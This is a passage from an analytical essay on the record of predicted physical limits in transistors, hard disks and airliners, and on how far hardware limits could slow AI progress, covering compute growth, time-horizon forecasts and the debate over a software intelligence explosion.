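Engineers passed 15 of the 25 limits. Three held outright, and seven held while computing improved by another route. None of those three was a claim that progress would end. Moore expected the doubling to slow down, Kogge thought a particular machine would be late, and Lohn and Musser expected one very steep trend to break.

The claims that failed differ most clearly from those that held in what they were about. Of the 15 claims about how small engineers could make or print something, 13 failed. The other 10 said that engineers couldn't have two things at once, stay within a budget or keep up a growth rate, and 8 of those held, at least on their own terms. A minimum size usually depends on several assumptions about materials, voltages and design, and it can change when engineers drop any one of them. Engineers often respond to a trade-off by giving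 up one of the two things, which makes the claim come true. For example, Zhirnov and colleagues said that density and speed couldn't both keep rising, and chipmakers gave up further increases in speed.

Stating the assumptions did not make a claim reliable. Hoeneisen and Mead restricted their limit to flat transistors with silicon dioxide insulators, and chipmakers beat it with transistors of that kind. SPIE's limit still holds for a single exposure, but it is so narrow that we can learn little from it about what a factory can print.

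Claims that cited several physical mechanisms were not more accurate for it. Wallmark and Marcus cited four and were far too pessimistic. Davari and colleagues relied mainly on one, leakage at low threshold voltages, and were right, because leakage doesn't depend on a material that designers can replace. Claims that gave dates were easier to check but no more accurate. The predictions from Thompson and colleagues, the 1999 roadmap and Kish were all wrong, even though they covered only the next four to eight years.

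Claims about cost did well in the table, but vaguer economic warnings have failed too. In 1996, many people thought billion-dollar factories meant that serious technical barriers were close. The chip-industry analyst Dan Hutcheson points out in Chip History's *When the death of Moore’s Law was greatly exaggerated* that chipmakers went on to spend ten times as much.

Some verdicts depend on how the claim was worded. Kish was right that size, speed and voltage couldn't all stay on trend, but tied the argument to a size of 40 nanometres. Without that number, the claim would count as a success. The memory wall that Wulf and McKee predicted failed to arrive on time largely because processor speeds began to grow more slowly, so the missed date is weak evidence that the problem was solved. Anyone who sorts 25 claims after learning how they ended will probably find some pattern, so the one found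 here needs checking against other technologies.

### Magnetic disks

A hard disk stores each bit in a magnetised patch of many tiny grains. Packing in more bits requires smaller grains, but heat can flip the magnetisation of a grain that is too small. The energy barrier against this is KV, where V is the grain's volume and K measures how strongly the material holds its direction of magnetisation. Evans, Chantrell and colleagues (2011) write in *Thermally induced error* that designers want KV to be at least 60 times the thermal energy, kT, so that data last ten years. The average time before a grain flips is proportional to e^(KV/kT). Halving the grain's volume reduces that ratio from 60 to 30 and shortens the average time by a factor of e³⁰, about ten trillion.

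A material with a larger K would help, but the disk's write head must then produce a stronger magnetic field to write to it. Charap, Lu and He (1997), in *Thermal stability of recorded information at high densities*, simulated this trade-off for the disks of the time, which were magnetised parallel to their surface. For materials that existing heads could write to, they found an upper bound of about 36 gigabits per square inch, which Weller and Doerner cite as about 40.

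Disks passed this bound without changing the basic method. Products with flat magnetisation exceeded 50 gigabits per square inch and laboratory versions exceeded 100, according to the IEEE Magnetics Society's *Assault on Storage Density of 1 Terabit per Square Inch and Beyond*. Evans and colleagues credit better error correction and more precise head positioning, neither of which Charap and colleagues had anticipated. *New Paradigms in Magnetic Recording* (2012) reports that manufacturers then switched to upright magnetisation, and density rose from 130 to 520 gigabits per square inch in under four years.

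Other forecasts of the same limit went as high as 100 gigabits, according to Semiconductor Digest. Manufacturers abandoned flat magnetisation near that figure, so the limit arguably held and was bypassed. The mechanism was the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on which forecast the table uses.

The newest disks use a laser to heat each spot as they write to it, because brief heating makes the material easier to magnetise. Without heating, a material with a very large K can need a field of more than 3 tesla, but Evans and colleagues put a realistic field for a write head at 1 tesla. By 2023, density had reached 1.5 terabits per square inch, about 40 times the 1997 bound, and Seagate had demonstrated 2.77 terabits, according to *Multi-level recording in dual-layer FePt-C granular film for heat-assisted magnetic recording* (2023). Seagate (2026) announced in March 2026 that it was shipping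 heat-assisted drives with more than 4 terabytes per disk.

As with transistors, growth slowed even though the forecast of a minimum size was wrong. Density had risen by about 40 percent a year for half a century, but it rose by only about 10 percent a year between 2012 and 2023, from 520 gigabits to 1.5 terabits. At the earlier rate, it would have increased about fortyfold over those eleven years instead of threefold.

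Evans and colleagues proposed a new limit of 15 to 20 terabits. The heat that makes a grain easier to write on also jostles it, so a very small grain may settle in the wrong direction. With growth of 10 percent a year from 2023, disks would reach 15 terabits in about 2047. This limit is conditional too, since a head with a stronger field would raise it. In *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era*, Trantham (2026) describes another possible way around the limit, recording three or more states in one spot instead of two.

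### Airliners

Airliners stopped getting faster without reaching a physical limit. The Boeing 707 of the 1960s cruised at 525 knots, while airliners in 2009 cruised at about 480 to 510, according to MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*. Flying faster burns more fuel per passenger, and modern engines are most efficient at somewhat lower speeds. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it served a small, expensive market, and many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise.

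Other qualities kept improving. The Geography of Transport Systems, a textbook site, compares how many passenger-kilometres aircraft could deliver in a year if they flew ten hours a day. The Boeing 747 could deliver 3.5 times as many as the 707, and the Airbus A380 1.5 times as many as an early 747. That is more than a fivefold gain in total, but it didn't help passengers who only wanted to arrive sooner. Similarly, the extra cores added to processors after 2004 were much less useful to people whose programs had to run step by step than to everyone else.

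Airliner speed is also a reason not to read too much into failed claims about physical limits. A forecaster could have shown that no law of nature stopped airliners from flying faster and still have been wrong to expect that they would.

### Why a simple count misleads

Hutcheson gives his record on Moore's law as "38:0" and compares belief in a coming limit to a conspiracy theory. He doesn't list the 38 cases, so nobody can check whether they include vague remarks, repeats or claims about clock speed, which did hit a limit.

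Published lists have a different problem, because people retell failed predictions more often than sound ones, which make duller stories. JEITA (2015), the Japanese electronics industry association, lists predicted limits of 1 µm for 1970, 0.25 µm for 1980 and 0.1 µm for 1990. Like the list in *Physical Limits of Silicon CMOS*, it contains only failures, and two of the sizes appear in both. Few people now remember the correct warning from Davari and colleagues as a forecast, because its content became textbook material. The table above surely has some of the same bias, since several of its entries are known mainly because later engineers quoted them as mistakes.

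JEITA likens the warnings to the boy who cried wolf, a fable in which the wolf eventually comes. Transistors can reach their final size limit only once, so the list of false alarms would look much the same whether that limit was one generation away or ten. Iwai, who in 2009 expected shrinking to continue for perhaps another 20 to 30 years, wrote in 2023 that it had almost reached its limit.

Many of the failures also share a cause. Hoeneisen and Mead assumed that a gate insulator couldn't be thinner than 5 nanometres. The 100-nanometre channel limit in the National Academies appendix rested on a minimum of 3 nanometres, and Thompson and colleagues put the minimum at 1.6. Engineers got past all three by making thinner insulators and tolerating more leakage, so these are closer to one failure than to three. The successes overlap in the same way, since Davari, Zhirnov and Esmaeilzadeh were all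 describing the consequences of heat.

A warning can also help prevent what it predicts. The roadmap's "red bricks" were requirements with no known solution, and Kahng's alternative definition was something that "REQUIRES billions of dollars in R&D investment". If companies develop a new insulator because of such a warning, and the insulator works, the warning counts as a failure even though it was right about what would otherwise have happened. Nobody knows how much of the investment would have happened without the warnings. Investment also doesn't solve every problem, since the new insulators dealt with only one of the two kinds of leakage in the 2001 roadmap.

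The record also depends on how people define the trend. If they can redefine it whenever it slows, every announcement of its end will look wrong. Moore complained in 1995 that "Moore's Law" had come to mean almost anything in the industry that made a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The doubling time went from one year to two, and some people later switched from counting components to counting calculations per dollar.

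Even when a claimed limit proves wrong, progress may not keep to schedule, because optimistic forecasts also have a poor record. The 2001 roadmap forecast 9-nanometre gates and 28.8 GHz clocks by 2016. Kahng's slides also include a cautious scenario without further innovation, in which clock speeds would double only every six years after 2005. Even that was too optimistic, because clock speeds haven't doubled in the 22 years since 2004. Markov cites a 2004 quantum computing roadmap that forecast 50 quantum bits by 2012, and blames such misses on assuming solutions long before anyone had developed them.

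### Inside and outside views

Forecasters can judge a new claim by taking an inside view or an outside view. They take an inside view when they study the mechanism and reason out what will happen, as Hoeneisen and Mead did with the space between source and drain. They take an outside view when they set the mechanism aside, find a group of similar cases, called a reference class, and assume the new case will turn out like most of them.

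In 1995, two engineers argued from the technical details that this time was different, though both knew that engineers had overcome the previous obstacle. Moore said in his talk that he had "learned not to predict an insurmountable roadblock", but he still wrongly wrote off conventional optics below 0.18 µm. Rabaey correctly warned in his textbook that no new technology seemed ready to solve the power problem.

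A forecaster who relied only on the past record would have been right in Moore's case but wrong in Rabaey's. By Kahng's figures, clock speeds had doubled every two years, so in 2003 that forecaster would have expected the doubling to continue. Clock speeds stalled the following year, for reasons Dennard's group had identified in 1974.

Forecasting from the mechanism, rather than from past cases, tends to work best when the mechanism is well understood and there are few close precedents. Chip limits have well-understood physics but also plenty of precedents, so neither method is clearly better. Precedents are useful for judging whether somebody will find a way around a limit, which the physics does not cover.

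Choosing the precedents for a new forecast is the hard part. A forecast that AI chips will stop improving could be grouped with claims about transistor size, claims about cost, or exponential trends of every kind, and people on each side can pick the group that supports their view. A more careful forecaster tries several groups, checks how much the resulting estimates differ, and then adjusts for anything known about the mechanism behind the predicted limit.

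### How far should the record shift a forecast?

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a record into a probability. If h of n past claims held, the chance that the next one holds is

(h + 1)/(n + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The estimate is 50 percent when there is no record, and it never reaches 0 or 100 percent with a finite record.

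| Cases counted | Failed | Held | Chance that the next claim holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutcheson's tally | 38 | 0 | 2.5% |
| All 25 claims, if bypassed limits count as failures | 22 | 3 | 15% |
| All 25 claims, if bypassed limits count as held | 15 | 10 | 41% |
| The same, with one entry for each shared cause | 8 | 7 | 47% |
| Only claims about size | 13 | 2 | 18% |
| Only trade-offs, budgets and growth rates | 2 | 8 | 75% |

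The fourth row merges the five failed claims about light, the three about insulators and leakage, and the two about atomic size. It also merges the three successful claims about heat and the two about the cost of training. The answer would also change if we corrected for failed claims being retold more often. If a failed claim is three times as likely to be remembered as a sound one, the 15 failures in the third row should count as five, and the chance rises from 41 to 65 percent. The factor of three is a guess, because nobody has measured the real one.

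Whether a bypassed limit counts as having held depends on what the reader is deciding. Someone considering whether to design a 10 GHz processor needs to know if the limit on clock speed will hold, while for a decision about investing in computing, it matters whether anything will make up for that limit.

The estimate should then change with the strength of the new argument. Suppose the argument rests on a quantity that engineers can't change, and that such arguments are four times as common among correct claims as among incorrect ones (four is again only an illustration). The odds in favour of the claim then quadruple. If the starting point is the record on size, the odds rise from 3:14 to 12:14, and the probability from 18 to 46 percent. The same argument raises the probability from 2.5 to 9 percent if the starting point is Hutcheson's tally, and from 75 to 92 percent if it is the record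 on trade-offs. Two people who agree completely about the physics could therefore differ by 83 percentage points because they counted different cases.

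## How much should a hardware limit count against rapid AI progress?

Even a limit on chips that is certain to hold might not slow AI much. A writer trained in computational neuroscience argued in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum essay, that AI will level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers everything humans know. One of the reasons was that Moore's law was slowing down. Getting from a hardware limit to a conclusion like that takes five premises:

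1. The limit is real, and computing will reach it soon.
2. It restricts something that AI needs more of.
3. Nothing else can make up for that thing.
4. AI can't keep improving quickly unless that thing keeps growing.
5. The growth that remains is too small to produce the capability in question.

The argument depends on all five premises. Someone who thinks each is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put the probability that all five are true at about 33 percent (0.8⁵).

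The essay's writer claimed that a single constraint is enough to stop exponential growth, but this is true only if nothing can substitute for what is constrained. Clock speeds ran into a real constraint in 2004, and the computing power available for AI has still grown exponentially since then because chipmakers added parallel units. Commenters also questioned whether AI would level off near human ability. People learn from far less data than language models do, so more efficient methods must exist, and growth might level off only far above the human level. The writer agreed that the argument about algorithms was the weakest part of the essay.

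History is mainly evidence about the first three premises. Engineers passed 15 of the 25 limits in the previous section, which is a reason to doubt that a newly announced limit is real and close. Another seven held, but computing improved by a different route, so anyone who expected those limits to stop progress was wrong about substitutes. The end of rising clock speeds is also evidence about what AI needs, because AI turned out to need more arithmetic units rather than faster ones.

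The last two premises have hardly been tested, because computing power kept growing throughout the rise of modern AI. The closest thing to a test came after 2018, when training compute grew more slowly but still more than fourfold a year.

### What if chips stop improving?

The growth of effective compute is the product of three factors:

growth in effective compute = chip price-performance × spending × algorithms

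In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that price-performance was growing 1.49-fold a year and the cost of the largest training runs 3.5-fold. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured growth in training compute.

The figure for algorithms is much less certain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated about 3-fold a year for language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6-fold, with results for different groups of models ranging from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold, and includes better training data as well as better algorithms.

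The table shows how fast effective compute would grow in each case, and how long a thousandfold increase would take:

| What stops growing | Growth a year, algorithms at 3-fold | Years to 1,000-fold | Growth a year, algorithms at 10-fold | Years to 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16-fold | 2.5 | 52-fold | 1.7 |
| Price-performance | 10.5-fold | 2.9 | 35-fold | 1.9 |
| Spending | 4.5-fold | 4.6 | 15-fold | 2.6 |
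| Both | 3-fold | 6.3 | 10-fold | 3.0 |

If price-performance alone stopped improving, a thousandfold increase would take about five months longer with the lower figure for algorithms, and less than three months longer with the higher one. If spending levelled off too, it would take 6.3 years instead of 2.5 with the lower figure, and 3 years instead of 1.7 with the higher one. Spending matters more because it has supplied about three times as much growth as better chips, measured in orders of magnitude.

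A limit on chips could also make spending level off sooner. If chips stopped improving, developers would have to multiply spending by 5.2 each year to keep training compute on its present trend. The cost of a training run would then rise from $1 billion to $1 trillion in 4.2 years instead of 5.5.

The loss from slower chip improvement also compounds. At 1.49-fold a year, price-performance improves about 54-fold in a decade. A developer whose budget had stopped growing would have no other source of more computing power.

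### Can spending keep growing?

Spending on computing had not levelled off by late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But spending can't grow faster than the economy indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put total investment in AI chips and data centres at nearly $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 percent of world output.

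Once leading developers can't take a larger share of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their computing power each year would require total investment to grow about 2.7-fold a year, even if chips keep improving at the current rate of 1.49-fold a year (4/1.49 ≈ 2.7). At that rate, investment of $1 trillion in 2027 would grow to exceed world output in under five years. Epoch AI considered such growth feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

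However, it did not expect progress to stop. Even with constant investment, companies would add chips every year, the chips would get better, and developers could find better ways to train models on the computers they had.

Training costs are rising partly because training runs are getting longer. Epoch AI found that the length of the largest runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months probably don't make economic sense. On the current trend, developers will reach that length around 2027. Unless they then add chips faster, the cost of a run will grow 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold (3.5/1.4).

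Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for a much larger one. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, which would delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

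That forecast started with OpenAI's computing growing 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI then planned to triple its spending on computing to $50 billion in 2026, so the slowdown has not begun there. Companies can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. But the forecast is mostly about projects much larger than any that exist today.

### How long would slower growth delay AI?

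Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to estimate how many years slower growth in computing would delay AI progress. They measured progress by the time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. On METR's tests, which are mostly software tasks, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

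They assumed that better algorithms come from experiments, and that developers can run more experiments only if they have more computing power. This gives

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + s) × growth in computing power

where growth is in orders of magnitude a year, γ is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and s is how strongly algorithms respond to more experiments. With γ at about 0.45 and s at about 0.95, the horizon grows nearly as fast as computing power. If growth in computing power falls by half, the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

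Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of in 2029 on the old trend. An 80 percent success rate would come seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because developers have to make more of the progress after growth has slowed.

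To test the model, they compared larger and smaller versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the language models within each family differ in computing power but hardly at all in training method. The horizon rose with computing power roughly as the formula requires, though it flattened a little for the largest models. If that flattening is real, the delays would be longer, with week-long tasks delayed by seven years instead of two. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two model families.

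Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. Halving the growth in computing power would then reduce the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. But the forecast rules out a large acceleration from AI systems that do the research themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, also predicts that limits on computing power will slow the horizon's growth somewhat. However, it predicts that AI will take over a substantial part of AI research once the horizon reaches tens of hours, well before month-long tasks.

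### Could AI research speed up without more chips?

AI systems already help with this research. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. If AI systems eventually did all the research, software that halved the computing power needed to run each AI researcher would let the same chips run twice as many.

Ideas become harder to find, which can slow software progress. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1, progress stays steady, because the next doubling takes twice as much research and there are twice as many researchers to do it. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes longer.

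In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that the feedback from automating AI R&D could be strong enough for progress to accelerate with no additional hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would occur in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

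Critics reply that researchers can't find out what works just by thinking. They have to train models to test their ideas, and this takes computing power. Economists would describe the problem with a formula such as

speed of progress = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p)

where K is the computing power for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, both set to 1 today. The number p describes how easily one can replace the other. If p is negative and K stays at 1, even unlimited labour can't raise the speed above 2^(−1/p).

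Writers at Epoch AI had used a p of −0.4, based on a study of American factories, as an illustration. At that value, unlimited labour would make progress at most about six times as fast, and progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find. With a p of −0.2, the maximum would be 32 times as fast.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argued that factories are a poor guide to AI research, because studies of them measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. AI researchers could also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and run more of them on small models. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the number of experiments can rise even if the number of chips doesn't.

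Critics can object that only experiments close in size to the largest models help improve algorithms. Davidson pointed out that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This is a good reply, but researchers also had far more computing power for smaller experiments every year, and that would end if hardware stopped growing.

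Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between researchers and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by shifting their spending strongly towards computing, then computing and researchers can probably replace each other.

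Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when replacement is easy. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58 for researchers and computing power when they counted raw computing power. When they accounted for experiments having to grow with the largest models, their estimate was roughly zero, which means that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. They had only 27 data points and had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, concluded that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

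A separate problem is that some improvements work better in larger models. *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments that compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP, far beyond the range of the experiments, gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold.

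If much of the measured progress in algorithms comes from using a few inventions at ever larger scale, that progress will slow when training compute stops growing, and the bottom row of the table above is too optimistic. But much of the progress may instead come from better training data, which might depend less on scale. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, also considers it crucial whether improvements found on small models work on large ones.

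*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. In its model, rapid AI progress requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough and the computing power needed for each automated task to fall quickly enough. If AI can do only some of the tasks, the rest limit progress however many copies are running. If it can do nearly all of them but still needs just as much computing power for each one, the same chips have to be spread over more tasks.

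Each condition has a threshold of 1. Tadepalli estimated 3.45 for the spread of automation and 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency. Progress accelerated without limit in 49 percent of the simulations. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, which is what the critics are worried about, so this figure is not an overall probability. It also depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, ranging from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement to 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest.

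The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gave a 10 to 40 percent chance of at least five orders of magnitude of progress in under a year without more hardware. *The least understood driver of AI progress* leans towards the view that bottlenecks are strong, but still gives about a 15 percent chance of software progress on that scale in a year.

### How much room is left?

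Whether a capability is out of reach depends on how much effective compute can still grow. Forethought made a rough estimate for each source of growth:

| Source | Remaining room, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | About 12 |
| Chip technology | 2 with present designs, about 6 near the Landauer limit |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | About 5 |
| Chip production, using all the sun's energy | About 14 |

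The software estimate starts from the human brain. Forethought estimated that a person's lifetime learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 30 years at 10¹⁵ operations a second. It assumed that GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If each operation in that training were as useful as one in the brain, human learning would be five orders of magnitude more efficient than GPT-6's training.

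The brain isn't the limit either, because people spend little of their lives in concentrated study and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Davidson and Houlden estimated that better data and algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15. Forethought used the midpoint, 12.

This figure could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude. If the largest training run of 2026 used about 10²⁷ FLOP, as the earlier trend suggests, the same method gives a midpoint of 10 instead of 12. The estimate for the brain matters even more. If the brain performs 10²¹ operations a second, as Dettmers proposed in 2015, human learning would take 10³⁰ FLOP, and the first five orders of magnitude would disappear.

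For chip production, Forethought started from AI chips' share of the world's electricity, which was 0.1 to 0.3 percent. That share could rise about a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 percent, and solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would allow a 300,000-fold increase, or a little over five orders of magnitude, though this estimate is based on available sunlight rather than on anyone's plans to build.

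Adding about 6 orders of magnitude for chip technology brings the total on Earth to about 23. If chips never improved again, 17 would remain. Chip technology therefore contributes less to the total than software does, even if the software estimate is several orders of magnitude too high. Present chip designs still allow a 200-fold gain, which equals only about two years of recent growth in effective compute, at 16-fold a year.

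Forethought said it was less confident than usual in these methods and conclusions. It deliberately left out human constraints, and warned that regulation or diminishing returns could slow progress long before physical limits do. The estimates also have no dates, and building enough solar panels and chip factories to use up five orders of magnitude could take many decades.

### Why limits still matter

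The slowdown in clock speeds is the best reason not to dismiss hardware limits. Clock speeds have never returned to their old rate of growth, and extra cores did little for programs that have to run step by step. If AI research turns out to depend on a sequence of large experiments, more AI researchers might be a similarly poor substitute for more chips.

Progress can also slow without reaching any physical limit. Doubling chip density has taken more and more researchers, and AI developers may similarly need more effort for each gain as they use up the easier improvements in software. More AI researchers could supply that effort, but only if their numbers grow faster than the difficulty of the work.

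The factors in the worked example can also slow down together. Less progress in chips makes large training runs more expensive, so investors may stop funding them sooner. Smaller budgets mean fewer experiments, which may slow progress in algorithms. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress gradually stops if computing power stops growing. On that assumption, the table's bottom row would start at 3-fold or 10-fold a year and fall towards no growth.

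Temporary delays matter too. Someone who predicts that AI will manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029 still expects it to manage them, but the four extra years would give governments time to pass laws and researchers time to study the risks. Davidson warned that a software intelligence explosion could leave society too little time to prepare, so people who expect rapid progress also have reason to care whether hardware would slow it down.

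A claim that hardware will delay AI by several years needs much less support than a claim that it will stop AI below human ability. A delay requires only that growth in computing power slows and that software doesn't soon make up the difference. A permanent stop also requires the final premise, which the estimates of remaining room do little to support.

### Questions to ask about a new limit

- Which quantity is supposed to stop improving, at what value and by what date?
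- Which materials, designs or methods would engineers have to keep using for the limit to hold?
- Does AI need that quantity, or something that merely used to improve along with it, as arithmetic speed did with clock speed?
- What could replace it, how much would the replacement cost, and for which kinds of work would it fail?
- How much of AI's recent growth came from it? For chip price-performance, the answer is about 10 to 15 percent of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude.
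- Would reaching the limit also reduce spending or slow down research on algorithms?
- How much more effective compute does the capability in question need, and what is that estimate based on?
- Does the argument support a delay or a permanent stop, and if a delay, of how many years?
- What result in the next year or two would show that the claim is wrong?
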